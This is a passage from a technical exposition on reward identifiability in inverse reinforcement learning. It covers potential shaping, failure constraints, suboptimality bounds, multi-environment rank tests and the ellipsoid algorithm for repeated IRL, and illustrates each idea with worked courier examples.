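Every potential after the first cancels. After n steps the remainder is −γⁿV(sₙ), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore raises the value of every policy by the average potential of its starting states, whatever the policy does afterwards. In terms of occupancy measures, r′·d = r·d + (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]. If the success and the failure have the same distribution over starting states, it follows that

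r′·(d_E − d_F) = r·(d_E − d_F).

The shaped reward satisfies a failure constraint exactly when the original does, for any margin.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how it affects other quantities, including the returns of short stretches of behaviour, where the shaping terms do not fully cancel.

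### Different starts and different ends

If the two routes start in different places, shaping changes the gap between their values by the difference between the starting potentials. Suppose the successful route starts at the depot, crosses and delivers, for a true value of 9, and the failed route starts in town and crosses back and forth, for a true value of 0. Raising the town's potential to 20 raises the failed route's value to 20 and leaves the successful route's at 9, so the constraint excludes a reward that ranks every policy correctly. Raising the depot's potential far enough makes any reward satisfy the constraint, even one that penalises deliveries.

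On its own, such a comparison does not rule out any ranking of policies. It becomes informative when the learner also has a comparison in the opposite direction, where a success from town beats a failure from the depot, because adding the two inequalities cancels the potentials.

Finite clips are a more useful exception. Shaping adds V(s₀) − γⁿV(sₙ) to the return of an n-step clip, so it can change the difference in return between clips that end in different states or have different lengths. For example, one step of delivering has a true reward of 1 and a shaped reward of 1.2, while one step of leaving town has a true reward of 0 and a shaped reward of 2. A judge who prefers the delivery clip rules out the shaped reward.

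Skalse and colleagues prove that if a judge with Bradley–Terry errors compares all possible clips without limit, only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined. The result requires some odd comparisons, such as a single step against an empty clip, and assumes that the judge adds up the rewards within each clip and ignores the state the courier ends in. If the judge also counts what the courier can earn from that state onwards, this future value includes the missing potential, and shaping is undetectable again. Comparing complete episodes doesn't reveal shaping either, because a terminal state, where no more reward is possible, must have a potential of zero.

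### Counting the undetectable directions

With S states and A actions, a reward consists of S·A numbers. A shaping potential has one free value per state, and different potentials always change the reward differently. If two potentials changed it in the same way, their difference V would satisfy V(s) = γE[V(s′)] for every state and action. At the state where |V| is largest, this gives |V(s)| ≤ γ|V(s)|. Since γ < 1, V must be zero everywhere, so the two potentials are the same.

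Shaping therefore accounts for exactly S of the S·A directions in which the reward can change. Comparisons from matching starts can provide information about at most the other S(A − 1). In the bridge example, these comparisons cannot detect two of the four directions. One of the two adds the same constant to every reward, and it comes from giving both places the same potential.

Most sets of failures leave much more of the reward undetermined. A grid of 100 cells with four moves has 400 reward values, so the reward can change in 400 independent directions, 100 of which are shaping. Each failure supplies one difference vector, so 50 failures leave at least 350 directions in which the reward can change without altering any of the gaps. Some of these directions involve only states that neither route visited, where d_E − d_F is zero and the constraint places no condition on the reward. Multiplying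 the whole reward by a positive number also preserves every zero-margin constraint, as it did for the courier.

Even comparing every pair of policies would leave some of this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state while preserving its average over next states, so it does not arise if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Failure constraints therefore leave at least shaping and scale undetermined. Any finite set of strict comparisons leaves more undetermined, because the rewards that satisfy it form an open set.

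Ranking single trajectories can reveal less about a reward function than ranking policies by their average reward. Suppose a dispatcher ranks three days from best to worst. Scores of 10, 6 and 0 and scores of 10, 2 and 0 both fit this ranking, but the middle day is better than an even chance of the best or worst day only under the first set. Skalse and colleagues find that in some environments even a complete, error-free ranking of clips does not determine an optimal policy. Comparisons with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model are more informative, because the error rates also reveal the size of the differences.

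### One constant per prompt

In the one-step form used for language models, γ = 0 and the shaped reward is r(x, y) + V(x), where V(x) is an arbitrary constant for each prompt x. This is a special case of the general formula for softmax behaviour in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026).

With 1,000 prompts and four outputs for each, the reward function has 4,000 values. Adding the same constant to all four rewards for a prompt doesn't change how its outputs compare, so 1,000 directions are undetectable. If raters compare only the first output with the second and the third with the fourth, each pair can have its own constant, and the number of undetectable directions rises to 2,000.

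The constants don't affect a choice among outputs to the same prompt. But because pairwise comparisons leave the constants undetermined, they can't justify a fixed threshold, such as withholding every output that scores below zero, or show which of two prompts received the better answer. A neural network trained on the pairs will still assign a constant to each prompt, but that constant comes from the network's architecture and training procedure, so it needs checking against other data before anyone relies on it.

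### What a demonstrator's full policy reveals

A demonstrator who makes mistakes in a known way provides much more information than a set of failures. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight λ, and that the learner knows the complete policy π, the transition probabilities, λ and the discount factor. They prove that each choice of potentials v gives exactly one reward that explains the policy:

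r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here v is the demonstrator's value function, including the bonuses. The policy gives no information about v because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The policy therefore supplies only S(A − 1) independent numbers, leaving S free. These are the same S shaping directions that failure constraints leave undetermined.

Skalse and colleagues prove that behavior under the softmax rule based on optimal values also determines the reward up to shaping, if the reward depends only on state and action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite to general state and action spaces.

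If the model of the demonstrator is right and the learner has the full policy, failures add no information. As van der Laan and colleagues show, the learner can use log π as a reward and still get the correct difference in value between any two policies. In the bridge example, a softmax courier with temperature 1 stays in town about 84% of the time and, when at the depot, crosses about 67% of the time. The log probabilities are −0.17 for staying in town, −1.86 for crossing from town and −0.41 for crossing from the depot. With these as rewards, and starting in town, delivering forever has a value of about −1.7 and crossing back and forth about −11.7. The gap is 10, as it was under the true reward, so the learner could have predicted the dispatcher's verdict without seeing a failure.

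In practice, learners have limited demonstrations and an imperfect model of how people err. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the softmax rule based on optimal values still ranks policies correctly if its temperature is wrong, but that no other error in the model has this guarantee. A failure constraint doesn't depend on the demonstrator's error rate, so it can be used to check the learner's model of the demonstrator. If the dispatcher prefers the route with the lower log π, either the label or that model is wrong.

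### When the environment changes

Shaping is harmless as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same, because every policy keeps its rank. But the term E[V(s′)] uses the transition probabilities from when the learner inferred the reward. If those probabilities change, the potentials no longer cancel, and each action is left with an extra reward of

γ(E_new[V(s′)] − E_old[V(s′)]).

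Suppose the bridge closes, so that trying to cross leaves the van where it is. In town, the extra reward for trying to cross is 0.9 × (2 − 0) = 1.8. Each failed attempt has a shaped reward of 2, compared with 1.2 for delivering. A courier trained on the shaped reward would therefore try to cross forever and earn a true value of 0, when delivering would have earned 10. Comparing full routes from the same start while the bridge was open could not have ruled this reward out.

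Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. When the bridge is open and the discount factor is below 0.4, the shaped reward favours leaving town and waiting at the depot, although delivering is still best under the true reward.

One apparent remedy is to let the reward depend on the actual next state, so that shaping adds V(s) − γV(s′) after each transition. A failed crossing then scores 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, less than delivering. Skalse and Abate prove that this form of shaping preserves the ranking of policies under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same.

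With the bridge open, a crossing never ends where it began, so the data do not constrain the reward for one that does. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the original and new environments, rewards that fit the original data can have any expected values in the new one. This ambiguity, called S′-redistribution, disappears when rewards depend only on state and action.

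Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists who study sequential choices face the same problem. Their example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past behaviour alone to show what a large cut would do. Researchers instead estimated consumers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. When more than one reward function fits the data, such predictions depend on which one the researchers choose.

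### Removing shaping by convention

A normalisation selects one reward from those that differ only by shaping. Econometricians often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, an approach that Kang traces to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's 2002 work. If the learner sets the reward for crossing to 0 in both places, all potentials must be zero, so it recovers the courier's true reward. If it sets the reward for staying to 0 instead, it gets 0 for delivering, −10 for leaving town and 9 for entering it. Both rewards satisfy the same failure constraints, but only the first convention matches the dispatcher's actual reward.

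Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor to a condition on the average reward under a reference policy in each state. They suggest using knowledge of the subject to choose this condition, for example by giving an outside option zero immediate reward. Skalse and Abate describe normalisations that need no such knowledge. One subtracts V^π(s) − γE[V^π(s′)] from each reward, where V^π is the value function of any fixed policy π, and another picks the reward with the smallest sum of squares. These normalisations are useful for comparing two learned rewards, because rewards that differ only by shaping become identical, but they do not show which of those rewards the demonstrator has.

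Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features can also remove shaping terms, because such a sum may be unable to express them. This gives the true reward only if the true reward is also a weighted sum of those features.

### Observing behaviour in two environments

Data from a second environment can remove the ambiguity due to shaping without a convention. Cao and colleagues consider two softmax demonstrators with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If no non-constant change to the reward is shaping in both environments, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same condition from shaping potentials.

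Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let P_a and Q_a be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

[I − γ₁P_a, I − γ₂Q_a]

for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2S − 1, meaning that it has 2S − 1 linearly independent rows.

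With two places, the required rank is 3. For the bridge when open and when closed, with a discount factor of 0.9 in both cases, the matrix is:

| Action | Town, open | Depot, open | Town, closed | Depot, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cross from town | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cross from depot | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Subtracting each "stay" row from the "cross" row for the same place gives (0.9, −0.9, 0, 0) and (−0.9, 0.9, 0, 0). The second is the negative of the first, so the matrix has three independent rows and passes the test.

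With the bridge closed, both of the courier's actions in town lead to the same future, so how often it chooses each one depends only on their immediate rewards. Under the true reward, a softmax courier delivers about 2.7 times as often as it tries to cross, but under the shaped reward it tries to cross about 2.2 times as often as it delivers.

A second environment makes failure constraints more informative in the same way. If the dispatcher says that trying to cross a closed bridge is worse than delivering, that rules out the shaped reward. When two environments pass the rank test, adding a constant is the only change to the reward that no comparison within either environment could detect. The scale of the reward and the usual range of directions would still be undetermined.

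The environments need not differ physically. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough if the actions affect the next state in varied enough ways, as they do in the bridge example. Cao and colleagues find that a deadline can also be enough if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the reward for the final state. As the deadline approaches, behaviour depends less on future rewards and more on immediate ones. For the bridge, two-step trips starting in town would be enough.

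Adding environments does not help identify how the reward depends on a variable that the agent cannot influence. If the courier's state includes the weather, a bonus for sunny days never affects a choice, because the courier gets it whatever they do. Rolland and colleagues prove that such variables make the reward unidentifiable from any number of demonstrators, even if the weather follows different patterns in different places.

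The experiments include cases of both kinds. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. A 100-cell grid also passed when moves went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. A grid with wind failed because the agent had no influence on the wind. But after the learner observed four demonstrators under different wind patterns, the inferred reward was good enough to train an optimal policy for new wind patterns. The remaining ambiguity did not affect any decision in those environments.

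## What is gained by knowing how bad a demonstration was

A failure constraint puts a lower limit on a loss, because the failed route must score at least m below the success. People often know that an imperfect demonstration was not too bad. A racing team, for instance, may know roughly how far its test drivers fall short of its champion. A suboptimality bound turns this knowledge into an upper limit on the loss.

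Suppose a courier can take the main road or the back road, and each road has a reward between 0 and 1. The possible pairs of rewards fill a square of area 1. An experienced courier takes the main road, and a trainee takes the back road. The learner knows that the main road is the better choice.

| What the learner knows | Area left |
|---|---|
| The main road is at least as good | 0.5 |
| It is better by at most 0.5 | 0.375 |
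| It is better by at most 0.1 | 0.095 |
| It is better by at least 0.3 | 0.245 |
| It is better by 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.065 |

In general, an upper limit of ξ leaves an area of 0.5 − (1 − ξ)²/2, and a lower limit of m leaves (1 − m)²/2.

The upper limit of 0.1 leaves the smaller area but does not rule out any ranking. The rewards (1, 0) violate it, but (0.1, 0) satisfy it and still favour the main road. A learner can scale the reward up to meet a larger margin or down to meet a tighter suboptimality bound.

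An upper limit is more useful when combined with a failure. Suppose a third courier takes a farm track, and the dispatcher says this was worse than the main road by at least 0.3. If the back road is worse than the main road by at most 0.1, then the track falls short of the main road by at least three times as much as the back road does, and rescaling the reward cannot change that ratio.

### When one demonstrator is optimal

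*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal expert and several suboptimal ones. For each suboptimal expert i, the learner has a bound ξᵢ on how far the value of the expert's policy can fall below the optimal value from any starting state.

They start from a decomposition that Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues published in 2021. Every reward that makes the optimal expert's policy optimal has the form

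r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a).

The terms in V are potential shaping. The penalty ζ(s, a) is never negative and is zero for every action the optimal expert takes. −ζ(s, a) is the advantage of action a, the change in value from taking a once and then following the optimal expert.

Along any route, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which equals the optimal value from there. The amount that expert i loses is therefore the discounted total of the penalties it collects. The bound requires that, for every starting state s′,

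Σ_s dᵢ(s | s′) Σ_a πᵢ(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ,

where dᵢ(s | s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that expert i takes action a there. Each suboptimal expert thus adds one linear inequality on ζ per starting state.

Suppose a van stays in town, the discount factor is 0.9, and at each step the driver either delivers or takes a break. The optimal driver always delivers, and a trainee takes a break half the time, so the trainee spends 5 of the 10 discounted visits to town on breaks. Let ζ be how much worse a break is than delivering. If the trainee's loss is at most 1, then 5ζ ≤ 1, so ζ is at most 0.2. Without the trainee's demonstration, ζ could have been as high as 1. If the trainee took breaks only 5% of the time, the limit would be 2, which rules out nothing because ζ was already at most 1. So the more often a nearly optimal driver takes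 an action, the less that action can fall short of the optimal one.

The inequality has no effect when expert i behaves exactly like the optimal expert, because expert i then incurs no penalty. It also has no effect when ξᵢ is at least 1/(1 − γ), since no policy can lose more than that with rewards between 0 and 1. It does not limit the penalty for any action that expert i never takes. The most informative experts are therefore those who behave very differently from the optimal expert but do almost as well.

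Such experts may be hard to identify without already knowing the reward. Poiani and colleagues give formulas for deriving ξᵢ from other information. If an expert is optimal for the same reward but uses a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, its loss is at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, the bound is about 1.8, out of a maximum possible loss of 10. With γ′ = 0.8, it is 10 and therefore useless. Another formula covers experts whose behaviour is optimal under different transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9, its bound is 180 times the largest total difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities, so it is useless once that difference exceeds about 0.056. Both formulas are informative only about experts whose discount factor or transition probabilities are almost the same as the optimal expert's.

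Poiani and colleagues illustrated the effect in a forest-management problem with ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Their suboptimal experts were the intermediate policies that a standard planning method produced before reaching the optimal one. The experts' bounds lowered the largest possible penalty to well below 10 for many state-action pairs. However, the researchers computed each bound from the true reward, which a real learner would not have.

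They also measure the benefit by volume. Suppose the optimal expert leaves one action unused in each of ten states, and suboptimal experts lower the limit on each penalty from 10 to 1. The upper bound on the volume of possible penalties then falls by a factor of ten billion. But if every ξᵢ is positive, any reward that makes the optimal expert's policy optimal still satisfies all the limits once it is scaled down enough. The suboptimal experts therefore don't narrow the range of possible ratios between penalties, which determine how the learner should trade one mistake against another.

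### What the smaller set costs in data

The inequalities involve the experts' action probabilities, which a learner has to estimate. Poiani and colleagues assume a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action. Each query returns a next state and one action from every expert. To estimate the set of feasible rewards to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, the number of queries in the worst case is at least of the order of

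SA (S + log(1/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This cost comes from the optimal expert alone, so adding suboptimal experts never makes the worst case easier.

They can make it harder. Let p be the smallest probability with which any suboptimal expert takes an action that it sometimes takes, and let ξ be the largest of the bounds. When ξ is less than p, some problems also need at least of the order of

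(ξ/p)² S log(1/δ) / (ε² p)

queries. Rare actions are the cause. An action's probability appears in the denominator of the limit on its penalty, so a small error in estimating that probability can change the limit a lot. Poiani and colleagues prove that querying every state and action equally often is enough to match these minimum costs, up to constant and logarithmic factors, when ξ is at most p.

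### When no demonstrator is optimal

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has an occupancy measure d_k and a declared bound ε_k, and a candidate reward must satisfy

max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k

for every demonstrator. The feasible set is the intersection of the sets that these conditions define. Rewards are again non-negative and sum to 1, so every loss lies between 0 and 1.

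Finding the best policy for each candidate reward would be slow, so Kim and colleagues add a variable v(s) for each state and require v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every action a. Any such v is at least as high as the optimal value. Demonstrator k therefore meets its bound if (1 − γ) times the average of v over starting states is at most r·d_k + ε_k. These conditions are linear in r and v together, so a linear program can search the feasible set.

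The guarantees assume consistency, meaning that the declared bounds do not exclude any reward in the target set. This set contains the rewards the learner hopes to keep, all of which make the truly optimal policy optimal. If a trainee loses 0.12 and the dispatcher declares a bound of 0.1, the bound excludes the true reward, and the mistake may not be detectable from the rewards that remain. Declaring 0.3 would be safe but less informative.

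Checking exactly whether a new demonstrator shrinks the set takes an optimisation over the whole set, so Kim and colleagues also prove a simpler sufficient condition:

ε′ < α / |Z|.

Here ε′ is the new demonstrator's bound, |Z| is the number of state-action pairs earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. If the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, any ε′ below 0.2/50 = 0.004 shrinks the set.

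The proof uses a reward of 1/50 for each visited pair and 0 for everything else. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it is in the set. The new demonstrator earns nothing 20% of the time and so loses 0.004, and any tighter bound excludes the reward. This threshold is a fifth of what an optimal policy earns under this reward. It looks tiny because the rewards must sum to 1.

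### How close the set comes to the right rewards

Kim and colleagues measure success by the most the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward left in the set. They prove two upper bounds on this loss.

When the data include a good demonstrator, the gap is at most that demonstrator's bound plus the total absolute difference between its occupancy measure and the optimal one. The learner can apply this limit to any weighted average of demonstrators and use the smallest result.

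The two-road example shows how loose the theorem's limit can be. Suppose the main road's reward is p and the back road's is 1 − p, and the main road is truly better. A trainee takes the main road on 80% of days, with a declared bound of 0.2 on the loss. If the back road were better, the trainee would lose 0.8(1 − 2p), which is at most 0.2 when p ≥ 0.375. Values of p from 0.375 to 0.5 satisfy the bound, even though they favour the wrong road. The largest loss they imply for always taking the main road is 0.25, compared with the theorem's limit of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

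One failure would rule out all of these wrong rewards. If another courier always takes the back road and the dispatcher says this is worse than what the trainee does, then 0.8(2p − 1) ≥ 0, so p ≥ 0.5. The dispatcher doesn't have to say how much worse it is or estimate anyone's loss.

Suboptimality bounds alone can't achieve this in general. If every bound is positive, the set still contains a reward for every possible ranking of policies, including the reverse of the true one. Nobody loses anything under a constant reward, so adding a small enough multiple of a reward with the desired ranking keeps every demonstrator's loss within its bound. A small gap therefore means that the wrong rewards left in the set contain only small differences, but a policy trained on one of them could still be bad under the true reward.

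The other limit does not require a nearly optimal demonstrator. Suppose that for every reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, there is a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, such that

- demonstrator k's loss under r′ is within δ of its bound, without exceeding it, and
- the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′.

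Then the gap is at most δ.

An example with three roads shows why. Suppose the rewards for the main road, the back road and the farm track are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) under r′. A courier who always takes the back road loses 0.3 under r′, which exactly meets a bound of 0.3 on the loss. Now consider the wrong reward r̃ = (0.4, 0, 0.6), which ranks the track first. Under r̃, the main road is worth 0.2 less than the track, and its lead over the back road grows from 0.3 to 0.4. The courier's loss is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, twice the bound, so the demonstration rules out r̃ even though the courier never took the best road.

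Kim and colleagues prove that if, for every such r̃, some demonstrator can meet the condition, then finitely many demonstrators are enough. But the condition can never hold for a single choice between two actions, because any reward that favours the wrong action also reduces the right action's advantage over every demonstrator who errs. The condition also needs bounds close to the demonstrators' losses, and checking it requires knowing the optimal policy.

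### Choosing a reward from the set

Since the set always contains the constant reward, Kim and colleagues add ways to avoid it. The learner can penalise state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited, or add comparisons between demonstrators, which are failure constraints with known margins. Their main rule selects the reward that maximises

r·(d̄ − d_base),

where d̄ is the average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and d_base is that of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. The baseline plays the part of a failure, and the rule makes its margin as large as the bounds allow. For the trainee who takes the main road 80% of the time and a baseline that picks roads at random, the rule maximises 0.3(2p − 1). It selects p = 1, which gives the right ranking.

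Maximum-entropy and ranking methods also return one reward, but Kim and colleagues prove that both can remain badly wrong when the data include a demonstrator close to optimal. Maximum entropy can go wrong because it fits the reward to how often people take each action. Suppose one courier takes the main road on 99% of days, with a bound of 0.01, and three others always take the back road, with a bound of 1. Together, they take the main road on about 25% of trips. If the method assigns all four a reliability of 1, and rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, the predicted share can't fall below 27%, so the best fit gives the back road all the reward. In the feasible set, by contrast, the first courier's bound prevents the back road's reward from exceeding the main road's by more than about 0.01, and the other three bounds have no effect.

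If reliabilities are fixed in advance, giving bad couriers a lower reliability only raises how many are needed to outvote the good one. Kim and colleagues assume fixed reliabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) instead models each demonstrator's bias and randomness without prior knowledge of their expertise, so the proof does not show how well that method would do.

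The example against ranking methods has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two almost always take a mediocre one, and one always takes the worst. The ranking method uses only the fact that each of the first three demonstrators did better than the fourth. The mediocre action appears in two of these comparisons and the best action in only one, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives all the reward to the mediocre action.

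This example is a weaker argument for suboptimality bounds than it seems, because the feasible-set method is given the fact that the first demonstrator is optimal, while the ranking method is given no comparison between the best and mediocre demonstrators. With one such comparison, the ranking method would put the best action first. The example does show that comparing everyone with the same terrible failure gives little information about how the better demonstrators differ.

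### The grid-world and language-model experiments

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent from one cell to another. Demonstrators use the portals they know and act as if the others did not exist. In one case, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so the last demonstrator is optimal. In the other, each knows only one portal, which no other demonstrator knows, so adding demonstrators improves coverage but not quality. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps and had a declared bound of 0.1. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

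| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results for demonstrators with one portal each are more impressive, since no demonstrator knew more than a twentieth of the portals. They support the idea that broad coverage can replace an optimal demonstrator. But the simple shrinkage condition can't explain them, because demonstrators start anywhere on the grid and so visit about 400 pairs or more. That puts the threshold at 0.0025 or less, far below the declared 0.1.

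The measure also has a weakness, because a constant reward would score a perfect 0. The selection rule makes constant rewards less likely, but a fuller test would be to train a policy on each learned reward and measure the policy's performance under the true reward.

The language-model experiment avoids this problem by testing rankings. Each task was an arithmetic question to be answered with a chain of one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues used 2,000 tasks to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model, to score answers. On 200 further tasks, they checked how often it scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

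The feasible-set method favored the correct answer 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five, averaged over ten runs. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3% across the different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing. It learned to reward what was common in its training data, which were full of the word "unknown".

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the bounds. The feasible-set method also received a baseline answer with every tool name replaced by "unknown", and its objective rewarded the difference between the demonstrators and this baseline, which consists of the tool names the demonstrators got right. The maximum-entropy method had no such example of failure. Running the feasible-set method without the bounds, or giving the baseline to a ranking method, would have separated the two effects.

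The bounds may also be guesses. When nobody knows how suboptimal the demonstrators are, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. The bounds are then tuning parameters, and the consistency assumption may no longer hold.

### Very bad demonstrations and two-sided limits

An upper limit on how bad a demonstration was is weak evidence when the demonstration was very bad, because the limit has to be loose to be true. If the back road is worse than the main road by 0.9, a true upper limit must be at least 0.9. An upper limit of 0.9 leaves 0.495 of the original 0.5, while a lower limit of 0.9 leaves only 0.005.

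Learning that a route was a disaster is informative if the learner also knows the size of the loss and the scale of the reward. In the example of the courier's vases, the dispatcher said only that the route was worse, so the most disastrous route narrowed the range of rewards least.

Poiani and colleagues note the same reversal. Experts are most useful when they are close to optimal under upper limits and highly suboptimal under lower limits, provided in both cases that they behave differently from the optimal expert. Lower limits reverse the inequality on ζ but leave it linear. If the loss is known exactly, the inequality becomes an equation. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, and never the optimal one, the penalty for that action must then be (1 − γ)ξᵢ. With γ = 0.9 and a loss of 2, the penalty is 0.2.

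But these versions require the expert to lose at least ξᵢ, or exactly ξᵢ, from every state. Someone who makes one early mistake and then acts optimally loses nothing from the later states, so no reward function can satisfy a positive lower limit there. For ordinary failures, the learner should apply the limit only at the state where the failed attempt began.

Lazzati and colleagues define a feasible set without requiring an optimal expert. It contains every reward under which the demonstrator's loss, measured from the usual starting states, lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Setting L = 0 gives an ordinary suboptimality bound, and setting both to 0 gives the feasible set for an optimal demonstrator.

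With a positive L, this set can split in two. Suppose a courier delivers to one of ten equally likely addresses and either rings the bell or leaves the parcel. Ringing is worth θ at every address, between −1 and 1, and leaving the parcel is worth 0. The courier rings at nine addresses but not at the tenth, and the learner knows that the average loss is between 0.05 and 0.08. If θ is positive, the courier loses θ/10 by not ringing at the tenth address, so θ lies between 0.5 and 0.8. If θ is negative, the courier loses 0.9|θ| by ringing at the other nine, so θ lies between about −0.089 and −0.056. The learner knows the average loss to within 0.03 but not whether the courier rings too often or too rarely. A known success, such as that this courier does better than one who leaves the parcel everywhere, would show that θ is positive.

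The example also shows that learning the set can require a lot of data. If the courier rang at the tenth address too, a loss of at least 0.05 would be possible only if ringing were a nuisance. So a learner that has not observed the tenth address can't tell whether the positive values of θ belong in the set. Lazzati and colleagues use a problem of this kind to prove that learning the set reliably can take at least as many observations of the demonstrator as there are states, even when the reward has only one unknown weight. They propose scoring each reward by how far the loss it implies falls outside the limits, which a learner can estimate without observing every state.

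## How a sequence of mistakes narrows the reward

A learner often produces its own failures. It acts on its current guess at the reward, someone objects, and it revises the guess. Each failure then depends on the guess that caused it, so it is possible to prove how quickly a sequence of failures narrows the set of possible rewards.

Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh studied this process in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent acts for a person in a series of tasks. The reward in each task is θ* + R, where θ* is the person's own reward, which stays the same across tasks, and R is the known reward for that task. For a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a space, while θ* covers courtesies such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy's loss compared with the best policy is below a tolerance ε, the person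 does nothing. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates an optimal policy. The person has to judge only whether the loss is too large.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

Suppose θ* consists of k weights between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of each policy's feature expectations add up to at most 1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, the k-dimensional version of an ellipse, that contains θ*. It starts with the smallest ellipsoid around all the allowed weights, a ball of radius √k, and then repeats three steps:

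1. Take the centre c of the ellipsoid as the guess, and follow the policy that is best for c + R.
2. If the person objects, keep only the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c)·(μ_E − μ_F) ≥ 0. Here μ_E belongs to the person's demonstration and μ_F to the agent's policy.
3. Replace that half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it.

If the person does not object, the ellipsoid stays as it is.

Suppose a dispatcher dislikes couriers driving through alleys and through the park, with true weights (−0.6, −0.2) on the share of time spent in each. The tolerance is 0.01. On the first job, the courier can take route A, which is half alleys by time, or route B, which avoids both places. Route A pays 0.1 more. The agent starts with weights (0, 0), the centre of the circle, so it considers only the pay and takes A. Under the true reward, A is worth 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 compared with B, so the dispatcher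 objects and demonstrates B. The difference vector is (−0.5, 0), and the agent keeps the weights with θ₁ ≤ 0. The smallest ellipse around this half of the circle is centred at about (−0.47, 0) and has 77% of the circle's area.

The algorithm uses only part of what the agent has learned. The objection implies that −0.5θ₁ − 0.1 > 0.01, so θ₁ is below −0.22, but the cut goes through 0. The new ellipse also readmits some of the weights that the cut removed, up to θ₁ = 0.47. Because the demonstration is optimal, the agent could also compare it with every other available policy. When the person does not object, the agent's own policy is suboptimal by at most ε, but the algorithm ignores this bound.

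Because the demonstration is optimal, the failure mainly serves to pick out a comparison that is certain to cut through the centre.

### Why the true reward survives each cut

When the agent makes a mistake, its policy loses more than ε under the true reward:

(θ* + R)·(μ_E − μ_F) > ε.

But the agent chose that policy because it was best for c + R, so

(c + R)·(μ_E − μ_F) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels the task reward and leaves

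(θ* − c)·(μ_E − μ_F) > ε.

The agent therefore always keeps the half that contains the true weights θ*. Any weights θ that the cut removes satisfy (θ − c)·(μ_E − μ_F) < 0, and subtracting this from the last inequality gives (θ* − θ)·(μ_E − μ_F) > ε. The absolute values of the entries in μ_E − μ_F add up to at most 2, so the left side is at most twice the largest difference between a weight in θ* and the same weight in θ. At least one weight must therefore differ by more than ε/2, so no cut removes an allowed θ whose weights are all within ε/2 of those in θ*.

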